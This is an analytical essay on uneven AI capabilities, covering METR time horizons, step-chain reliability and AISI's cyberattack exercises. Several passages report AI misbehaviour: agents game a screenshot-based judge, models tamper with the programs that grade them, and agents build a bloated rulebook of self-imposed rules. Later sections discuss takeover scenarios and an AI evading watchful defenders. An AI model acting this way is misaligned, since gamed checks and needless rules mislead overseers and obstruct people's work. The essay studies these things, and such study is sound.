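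The agents turned "polish" into a test in which a new version of a world had to beat the old one on 12 screenshots, judged by a panel of AI models. Teams began improving only what those screenshots showed, so the agent in charge banned the practice and wrote stricter rules. The agents added another rule for each new problem and never deleted any. After 12 days the rulebook had 204 sections and about 87,500 words, and reading it used up much of an agent's working space. Getting one world approved took about a day. Mollick then had Fable 5.2 set up a separate team of agents as management consultants. Their report was too dense for him to read closely, but output recovered to more than 30 worlds a day.

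The weak points in these trials were taste, deciding what to leave out, and noticing that something had gone wrong. When Fable 5.2 rebuilt the poet W. H. Auden's famously demanding 1941 literature course, its first version was accurate but joyless. It could fix each fault in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it noticed none of them itself. This may be partly because such work is hard to check. An AI judge can easily compare two screenshots, but it is harder to assess whether 204 sections of rules are helping anyone.

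Mollick is one expert, and he picked the tasks himself and had no comparison group of people given the same instructions. His instructions may have caused some of the failures. He admits that he sometimes couldn't tell whether the AI had shown poor taste or he had failed to say what he wanted, and a human team might also have misunderstood a vague order to "polish". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Downes (2026) found the demonstration convincing, assuming Mollick was honest, but could not afford to test the model on the same tasks.

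### Measurements across fields and occupations

The benchmark results Zvi collects for Fable 5.2 are also uneven. The model leads the Epoch Capabilities Index with 173.4, against 169.8 for the runner-up. It scored 74.6% on a test of scientific work at the command line, up from 58.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. On a test of doctors' work it scored 64%, down from the best earlier Claude score of 68%, though Anthropic attributed the drop to noise. On a set of legal tasks for AI agents it scored 7.2%, up from 6.4% for the best earlier Claude model but behind GPT-6 Astra at 8.6%.

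Scores on different tests have no common unit, so 7.2% in law and 74.6% in science do not show that the model is ten times worse at law. The legal test may use harder tasks or stricter marking. The size of the gains is more informative. The newer model improved a great deal on one kind of work and hardly at all on another.

Covering whole occupations is harder. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) rates all 19,265 task descriptions in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, by whether a leading language model with ordinary tools could do the task to a professional standard. This covers far more of the economy than any benchmark, but the ratings are opinions about performance, and no model attempted the tasks. Among occupations that mainly involve thinking, the share of tasks rated as feasible correlates at only 0.48 with a measure of how much people use Anthropic's models for that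 work. Part of the difference may come from cost, law and habit, which the ratings deliberately ignore. The study also rates how far each task consists of producing something rather than judging it. This distinction fits Mollick's experience, but his trial is far too small to confirm it.

### Whether the gaps will close

Many people expect the unevenness to disappear, and Toner describes two versions of this view. In one, companies will soon be able to hire "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that do everything a human remote worker does, so nobody will need to work around AI's weaknesses. In the other, AI will learn to do AI research and then fix whatever it is still bad at. Her extreme example is a chart by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which labels GPT-2 a preschooler and GPT-4 a smart high-schooler, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher.

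There is also an economic reason to expect gaps to close. If AI does most of a job cheaply, the work that still needs a person becomes the expensive part, and Genewein and colleagues note that this increases the pressure to automate it. In December 2025 Mollick gave the example of making slides. AI models could already summarise a book for a presentation, but they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Once Google had a good enough image generator, its software could draw each slide as a picture. Mollick borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single problem that holds back a whole system. People may mistake such a problem for a permanent limit until someone solves it.

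Automated research may not close every gap, however, because a researcher needs to know whether a change has helped. An AI system can find out within hours whether a change has improved its mathematics, but it may have to wait as long as a human researcher would to find out whether its judgement of ten-year business strategies has improved. Automated research could therefore widen the gap at first by improving the skills that are already strongest. Extra computing power doesn't reliably improve every skill either. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) cites earlier findings that larger models may do worse on certain benchmarks and that more reasoning steps can make answers less accurate.

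Even a small gap in an AI's abilities can mean that a task still needs a person. Mollick describes researchers who used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, exhaustive surveys of medical evidence, in two days. The same work would have taken people about 12 years of labour. The AI was more accurate than the human reviewers, but it couldn't open supplementary files or email scientists to ask for unpublished data. These gaps caused fewer than 1% of the errors, yet the process still needed a person. Factors other than ability can also slow work down. AI might suggest ten times as many promising drugs, but each would still need a clinical trial, and recruiting and treating patients takes time.

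In Coey's simple model of such bottlenecks, the result of a job is the product of the results on its parts. Suppose a job has three parts and succeeds only if all of them do. An AI system succeeds at the parts with probabilities 0.99, 0.99 and 0.3, and a person with probabilities 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9.

| Who does the work | Calculation | Chance that the job succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.3 | 29% |
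| Person alone | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 58% |
| Whoever is better at each part | 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.9 | 88% |

The AI system is nearly perfect at two-thirds of the job but does worse than the person when each does the whole job alone. Together they do much better than either. But this works only if somebody can divide the job into parts and knows who is better at each, and the consultants in 2023 did not know who was better at each part. Coey points out that some jobs are too messy to divide, although companies have a strong incentive to reorganise them.

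AI could overtake humans at everything even if its abilities stay uneven, though people who expect lasting unevenness sometimes conclude otherwise. The writer Tomas Pueyo argues that human ability is roughly fixed while AI ability keeps growing, so even AI's weakest skills will eventually pass ours. Suppose that on some common scale an AI system is 80 points above people at proofs and 20 points below them at running a shop, and that both skills improve by 10 points a year. After three years it is 110 points ahead at proofs and 10 points ahead at running a shop. The gap between its two skills is still 100 points, but it is now better than people at both. Coey therefore thinks that judging AI by its worst performance, which catches up last, is a poor way to be cautious.

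Mollick replies to Pueyo that some weaknesses may improve more slowly than other skills, or perhaps not at all. If shopkeeping depends on lasting memory and nobody solves that problem, AI may stay 20 points below human level at it while getting much better at proofs. The two therefore disagree less about whether AI will remain jagged than about how fast its slowest skills will improve. The business plan and the robots have weakened Mollick's case somewhat since late 2025, but AI still had trouble with memory and judgement a year later, which suggests that he was right about some of the obstacles. Toner thinks AI may well surpass people at most or all things in the long run. But she argues that the order in which skills arrive will decide who gains power along the way, and that AI could be very disruptive long before it matches people at everything.

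An AI system might also be effective without closing the gaps in its abilities. Coey expects people to design new sequences of tasks using only steps that AI does well, which it could carry out more reliably than any person. A system pursuing its own goal could likewise choose methods that suit its strengths and pay people to do the rest. The AI shopkeeper Luna had no hands, so it hired two people to work in the shop.

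## How wide and how stable the measured boundary is

Because AI's abilities are so uneven, researchers need a unit that applies to very different tasks to measure how far those abilities reach. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. If there were a sharp line between what AI can and cannot do, a model would succeed at almost all tasks a little shorter than its horizon and fail at almost all tasks a little longer.

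### How METR finds a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure, which has four steps.

1. *Time people on each task.* METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, because 2 is the square root of 1 × 4. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and relies on an expert's estimate or on times from its own quality checks.
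2. *Run the model several times on each task.* The model works inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. METR chooses a scaffold on a small set of practice tasks and then runs the model six times on every task in the main set, about 1,000 runs in all. (Models in earlier rounds had around eight runs per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.) Reviewers check the runs for cheating.
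3. *Fit a curve.* METR uses the logistic formula from item response theory, with the logarithm of a task's length as its difficulty. Going from one hour to two therefore counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty.
4. *Read off the horizons.* The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times come to each task fresh, like a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knows the project could be much faster. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can replace two hours of an employee's work.

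METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each do one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

### The figures for 2026 and their limits

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR's original paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. More recent measurements put the doubling time at about four months.

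The 12-hour figure is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR wrote: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs both tasks that the model fails and tasks it solves, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its expanded set of tasks as "now nearly saturated". When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

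METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results on 20 November 2026. The post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, says that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding.

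In one of the new tasks, models had to design tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another new task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The exponential trend is therefore best supported for work that a program can grade.

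### From 80% to 20%

The distance between a model's 80% and 50% horizons shows how gradually its success falls away. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The ratio is

289 minutes / 27 minutes ≈ 10.7

A logistic curve is symmetric when lengths are on a logarithmic scale, so success should fall to 20% at a length 10.7 times greater than the 50% horizon, or about 52 hours. The same curve gives these other points:

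| Length of task for a skilled person | Chance that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 52 hours | 20% |
| 206 hours | 10% |

Each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third, so success declines gradually as tasks get longer. The last two rows are extrapolations, because METR had hardly any tasks that long, but even without them, the range from 27 minutes to nearly five hours is far too wide to be a sharp boundary.

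The slope also determines how long a task stays in the doubtful zone as models improve. If each new generation has the same curve, shifted towards longer tasks, a task that models complete 20% of the time will reach 80% once the horizon has grown by a factor of 10.7 × 10.7, or about 115. That is 6.8 doublings, which take about 27 months at four months each. One success in fifty attempts may be enough for someone attacking a bank, and going from that rate to 80% takes about 13 doublings, or more than four years. (This relies on the far tail of the curve, where METR has the least data.) Two people who accept all the same measurements could therefore disagree for years about whether AI "can" do a task.

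### A constant chance of failure

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model with a much narrower boundary. Suppose that an AI agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of finishing then halves with every additional stretch of a fixed length, much as a radioactive material decays:

P(success) = 0.5^(t / h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. Success is 80% at 0.32 times h and 20% at 2.32 times h. These lengths differ by a factor of 7.2 rather than 115, so a task would move from 20% to 80% in about 2.9 doublings, which would take less than a year. The idea is attractive because a long task consists of many steps, and one bad step can ruin it.

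METR's two published horizons for each model provide a rough test. The o3 and GPT-5 figures below come from a forum note in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, METR | 80% horizon if failure is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 30 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 93 min |

In all three cases METR's 80% horizon is shorter than a constant failure rate implies, so the models are less reliable on short tasks than Ord's formula suggests. The difference grows with each newer model. The test is imperfect because METR's logistic curve imposes its own shape on the data, but a factor of more than three for Opus 4.5 is hard to attribute to the curve alone.

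One possible explanation is that failures come early. An agent that misunderstands its instructions may go wrong in the first minute, while one that starts well usually finishes. Another is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Even if every task had a constant failure rate, the average success rate across easy and hard tasks would drop quickly at first, as the hard ones failed, and then level off. We can't determine from the two horizons which explanation is right.

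Data from real work suggest a width between those the two models predict. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported how often its coding agents completed research tasks on their own. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Doubling the length therefore cut the odds of success by 37%, close to the one third for Opus 4.5. The October figures were up from 23% and 13% in March. If the odds keep improving at that pace, the success rate on a task will take about 15 to 19 months to rise from 20% to 80%, compared with 11 months on Ord's model and 27 on METR's curve. The comparison is only approximate, because OpenAI estimated these success rates for its own models and seven months is a short record.

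### When human time is a poor ruler

All of these widths assume that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by fitting a flexible curve in place of the straight line.

The curve was nearly flat from 2 minutes to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 20-minute task is therefore hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 also takes a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

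This may explain why the 80% horizons in the last table are so close together. They rise only from 20 to 27 minutes, while the 50% horizons triple. All three 80% horizons lie just below the half-hour mark, after which tasks become harder again. METR's curve also probably exaggerates the width of the boundary. Task length only partly tracks difficulty, so sorting by length puts easy and hard tasks side by side, and success seems to fall more gradually than it would against a better measure of difficulty.

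### Smooth averages and sharp tasks

Even if task length were measured perfectly, METR's curve would not show how success varies between tasks of the same length, because it pools many tasks. If a model succeeds in half of all its attempts at ten tasks that each take a person two hours, it might have an even chance on every task, or it might always succeed at five and always fail at the other five.

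The difference matters to anyone who can try again. If a model has an even chance on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in six attempts with probability

1 − 0.5⁶ ≈ 98%

If a model always fails at a task, more attempts won't help. The two cases also lead to different expectations about progress. If every result is certain, a better model might pass six of the ten tasks, and the next one seven. The pooled curve would rise smoothly even though each newly passed task had gone from impossible to reliable in one step.

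Only repeated runs of the same task can separate these cases. In METR's published summary of such runs, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. That range was around GPT-5's horizon at the time.

GPT-5's six runs all had the same result on roughly two in three tasks. If each run had been a coin toss, all six would have agreed on only about 1 task in 32. Luck between attempts can account for at most about a third of the variation in GPT-5's results on these tasks, and differences between the tasks account for the rest. However, succeeding in all six runs doesn't establish that GPT-5 would complete a task every time. If it completes a task 90% of the time, it still has a 53% chance of succeeding in all six runs.

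The idea of a sharp boundary is partly right, but it applies to single tasks. Many tasks were clearly possible or clearly impossible for GPT-5, and a large minority were in between. Tasks that take humans about the same time fell on both sides, so human working time doesn't put the tasks in the right order, a problem shared by any single ranking of tasks.

A snapshot of one model also can't show how quickly a given task goes from impossible to reliable. Measuring that would require following the same task through a series of models, and METR publishes the raw data needed to try this. Until someone does, the pooled curve is a poor guide to how much warning people will get about a particular dangerous task. The average task may take two years to go from 20% to 80% success, while a specific kind of cyberattack may go from never working to nearly always working between one model release and the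 next.

### How far the boundary moves when the test changes

The position of the boundary depends on choices unrelated to the model, such as how long METR says each task takes a person. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in these human times included. METR normally ignores failed human attempts, and accounting for them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, giving Opus 4.5 a range of about 2 to 11 hours.

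The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't affect their growth rate. One untested possibility is that METR happened to assign stronger people to the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and could make the growth rate wrong as well.

Changing the tasks affects the estimates less. METR expanded its task set in January 2026 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026). GPT-5's horizon, for example, rose from a little over two hours to about three.

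**Supporting software.** The software around a model can matter much more. ARC-AGI-3 tests an AI agent in game-like environments it has never seen, without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the aim itself. People solve essentially all of the environments. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day, with different supporting software.

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* attributes the difference to the test set-up. The standard set-up used by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, discards the model's reasoning after every move so that models from different companies compete on equal terms. A second set-up, the "provider adapter", let Astra keep its reasoning between moves. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), the lower score came with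 Astra's reasoning effort at its maximum and the higher one apparently with a lower setting, so extra thinking does not explain the gap.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, says that the model "saturates" the test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports researchers' complaints that rival developers have no access to the adapter. This is a reasonable complaint about a league table. But for the question of what Astra can do, the higher score is more informative, because remembering one's own reasoning is hardly an exotic advantage, and anyone who puts the model to serious use will want it to do so. With only the standard result, an observer would have concluded that AI still fell well short of people at this kind of exploration. (The ARC Prize Foundation cautions that its environments are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world.)

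METR's estimates also depend on how it counts runs in which a model cheats, for example by tampering with the program that marks its work. In June 2026, different ways of counting these runs gave estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace.

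It isn't obvious how to count runs in which the model fakes the result. Counting them as successes inflates the horizon, because the model didn't do the task, but counting them as failures may make the horizon too short, because the model might have been able to do the work honestly. The two larger estimates are also far above 16 hours, the limit up to which METR trusts its tasks, so their exact values mean little.

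### Different horizons for different work

METR has compared horizons in other fields and found similar exponential growth from very different starting points. It expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. PulseAugur's *AI's autonomous task completion time horizon doubles every 7 months*, a machine-written summary of the comparison, gives 50 to over 200 minutes for software and reasoning, and much less for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Those figures are now old, but performance still varies widely between tasks. At OpenAI in October 2026, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

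The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a post from November 2026, he uses internal figures from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of real task at which models succeed 80% of the time. He gets about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards because some tasks were ambiguous or impossible. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

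Part of this gap comes from whom METR timed. By Naam's account, an expert in a particular field may work up to ten times faster than the general programmers METR used, so the same task would take less time inside a company. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. The estimates Naam criticises are also converted from each model's general capability score rather than measured by METR. The conversion uses a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index double the 80% horizon, and it extends to models beyond the range METR could measure well. Naam's evidence is therefore strong against using the chart to predict how much office work AI can take over, but weaker against using it as a record of progress on METR's own tasks.

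METR largely agrees about the limits. It found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further, arguing that we can learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers or threaten humanity. That is too strong, since a model that could not write a working program in ten minutes would pose little threat to computer networks.

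But Witkin quotes METR researchers' own list of ways their tasks differ from real work, and the list bears directly on the dispute over tools and goals. None of the tasks involves cooperating or competing with other agents. Few require a model to use a limited resource carefully, and few have severe consequences for a mistake. The tasks mostly test tool building, and they leave out much of what makes it hard to pursue a goal against opposition. Even if a model's time horizon on these tasks grew to several weeks, that wouldn't show whether the model could keep a shop solvent for that long while a supplier tried to cheat it.

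## How many-step tasks can turn from rare to reliable success

Toby Ord's model assumes a constant chance of failure in every minute of a task, and the same idea works for separate steps. Suppose a task has n steps, an AI system gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is

P(success) = pⁿ

For a task with 100 steps, small differences in p have large effects:

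| Chance of getting a step right | Mistakes per 1,000 steps | Chance of getting all 100 right |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 20 | 13% |
| 99% | 10 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 90% |

Someone who tested only single steps would see the success rate rise from 98% to 99.9% and might think progress had almost stopped, even though the system had gone from usually failing the whole task to usually completing it.

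Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the longest task that a system can complete at a given success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A system that gets 98% of steps right can complete a task of about 34 steps half the time, and one that gets 99.9% right can complete a task of about 693 steps half the time. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a system can complete at that success rate. Time horizons can therefore keep growing exponentially while the gains in accuracy on single steps shrink.

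If errors fall at a steady rate, a longer chain of steps delays success but doesn't make it arrive more abruptly. To go from 20% to 80% success, a 10-step task needs accuracy per step to rise from 85% to 98%, while a 1,000-step task needs it to rise from 99.84% to 99.98%. Although the second increase is much smaller, both require mistakes to become about seven times rarer, the same factor as in Ord's model. If the error rate halves every six months, either change takes about 17 months, and the longer task starts its change more than three years later.

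### Mistakes that cluster, spread or get repaired

Independence means that the chance of getting a step right is the same whatever happened before. Suppose instead that a system misunderstands its instructions in one run out of 100, gets every step of that run wrong, and otherwise makes no mistakes. Its accuracy on single steps and its success rate on the whole 100-step task are then both 99%. If the same mistakes were scattered at random, it would complete the task only 37% of the time.

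Even when steps aren't independent, the chance of completing a task is the product of each step's chance of success given that all the earlier steps succeeded. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) model staged cyberattacks this way in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. These conditional probabilities are harder to measure because testing each step separately doesn't reveal them.

The simple formula also assumes that the system never fixes a mistake. Suppose a system gets 98% of steps right at first, then notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes. Only 0.2% of steps stay wrong, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 13% to 82%. A system that learns to check its own work can therefore do much better on long tasks, even if it gets no better at doing each step the first time.

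Mistakes can also cause more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

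Accuracy on single turns fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. Very large models coped well with a long, error-free record, but they still did worse when the record contained mistakes. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

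Reasoning also helped models do more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't add more than about six numbers when it had to answer directly, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, could add over 100. At a success rate of 80%, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. If the chain formula applies, these lengths correspond to accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.95% per step, a difference that an ordinary test of single steps would miss. These models are now old, and adding numbers is much simpler than most work. But the experiment shows that a system can have the correct method for a task and still fail because the task is long.

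### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has an exercise much closer to a dangerous ability. An AI agent starts with access to a simulated company network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the exercise, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a saved version of a model in development) had completed it in 6 of 10.

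If the 32 steps are equally hard and independent, these results imply that accuracy per step rose from 96.3% to 98.4%:

0.963³² ≈ 0.30 and 0.984³² ≈ 0.60

A gain of about two percentage points on each step would thus have doubled the success rate on the whole exercise.

With only ten attempts, the newer checkpoint would lead by at least this much nearly one time in five by luck, even if the two were equally good. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second exercise, an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had never completed it. Epoch AI describes the April version of Mythos Preview as much stronger than an early internal one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was not far behind on the 32-step exercise. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports 2 completions in 10 attempts, and AISI's later post reports 3.

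The steps are probably not equally hard, though. If each step had a 96.3% chance of success, a system that stopped at its first mistake would complete about 18 steps on average, but the first checkpoint averaged 22. Its seven unfinished attempts reached about step 18, while the formula predicts about step 12. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, performed about as well as the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether a particular step was too hard for GLM-5.2 or the model was bad at sustaining a long operation.

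The number of steps is also a poor guide to difficulty. The industrial exercise has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but the newer checkpoint completed it half as often as the 32-step exercise.

Suppose that 31 of the 32 steps are easy and one is hard. Completion then rises from 30% to 60% because success at the hard step rises from 30% to 60%, and the number of steps doesn't amplify the improvement. The two explanations have different consequences for testing. If one step is hard, testing that step will show how close a model is to completing the exercise. If all the steps are equally hard, a model will score nearly perfectly on every single-step test while still failing most full attempts.

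### Whether jumps come from the scoring rule

Researchers had a similar dispute about early language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. On some arithmetic problems, for example, models did barely better than chance until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. Nobody could have predicted this improvement by extending the trend from the smaller models.

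Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule might create these jumps. A five-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is right, so it works like a five-step task. If accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 80% and then 95%, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 33% and then 77%. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers by how far they were from the correct ones, the improvement became much smoother. On a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

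This is a good argument for giving partial credit when forecasting. But the jumps still matter, because some real tasks give no partial credit. For example, a payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person.

Findings from 2025 suggest that scoring is only part of the explanation. Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small models repeatedly, changing only the random starting point. On some tasks, some of the models learned the skill and others did not, and the chance of success changed gradually with model size. A sudden jump in performance from one model to the next can therefore be partly due to luck in training.

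The results from AISI's 32-step exercise in 2026 fit Schaeffer's argument well. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished, while the first Mythos Preview checkpoint completed 22 and finished three times in ten. A solid improvement in steps completed looks like a change from never to sometimes when only finished attacks are counted.

AISI's results on shorter cyber tasks are harder to explain this way. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of tasks that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than this trend predicted. The scoring rule stayed the same, so it is unlikely to have caused this by itself, and the models probably improved unusually fast. But AISI had only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and it doesn't know whether the two models are an exception or the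 start of a faster trend.

### When a system can try again

Retrying has the opposite effect to a chain, because only one attempt has to succeed, as with the 300 attempts at a proof. For k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 0.3 probability of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 97%. Anterola and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an attacker who has two ways into a system and needs only one to work.

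Retrying helps even more when a system can repeat each step separately. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a system gets each one right 90% of the time. Without retries, it will complete the task about once in 38,000 attempts. If it can check each step and try it up to three times, it will get 99.9% of the steps right and complete the task 90% of the time. This takes only about 11 extra tries on average.

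For this to work, the system must be able to recognise success and must not keep making the same mistake, and its failures must have only minor consequences. Tool building often meets these conditions. A programmer can run a test after every change and throw away whatever fails, without having to tell anyone outside the project.

An action against people who are watching is different, because a failure may end the whole attempt. Suppose that opponents notice each failure with probability q and then stop any further attempts. If the system can otherwise keep trying, its chance of eventually succeeding is

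p / (p + (1 − p)q)

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success (p = 0.3), the chance of succeeding before opponents notice a failure is 81% if they notice one failure in ten, 46% if they notice half, and 30% if they notice all of them. AISI's network exercises have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model can make mistakes there that might end a real attack. AISI therefore says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Some hostile actions do allow retries, though, because a criminal caught by one company can often try another.

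### Sudden danger from gradual progress

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The book includes a story about an AI called Sable, which takes over by combining abilities such as hacking, persuasion, designing viruses and AI research. The philosopher Will MacAskill objected that the book relies on a sudden jump in ability. If progress stays gradual, people will encounter a series of weaker systems first. They can learn from these systems and use them to help make the next ones safe. (MacAskill takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously, but thinks the book is far too confident.)

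In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Zvi denies that the book relies on such a jump. Another reply is that progress is gradual but the danger need not be, because the danger depends on whether an AI system can outwit people. A system that gained only one IQ point a day could still go from outwitting people sometimes to outwitting them reliably in a short time.

Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, uses chess as an example of steady progress with a sudden result. He says computers have gained about 50 Elo points a year since 1985. A grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later.

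These numbers don't fit together. In the Elo rating system, a player who is D points ahead has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a draw counts as half a win. A score of 90% requires a lead of 381.7 points. Going from that lead to an equal deficit is a change of about 763 points, which takes about 15 years at 50 points a year. After ten years the grandmaster would still score 34%. The starting point is doubtful too, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, although it ran on special hardware.

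Fifteen years is not sudden, but the change would be much faster over a long match. Suppose the grandmaster and the computer play 101 games, without draws, and whoever wins more games wins the match. A gain of about 90 Elo points, or less than two years of progress, would raise the computer's chance of winning the match from 10% to 90%. Over many games, a small advantage in each one becomes a near-certain victory. It is unclear whether a conflict with AI would be more like one game or 101, but a contest made up of many small decisions would favour the slightly better side in the same way.

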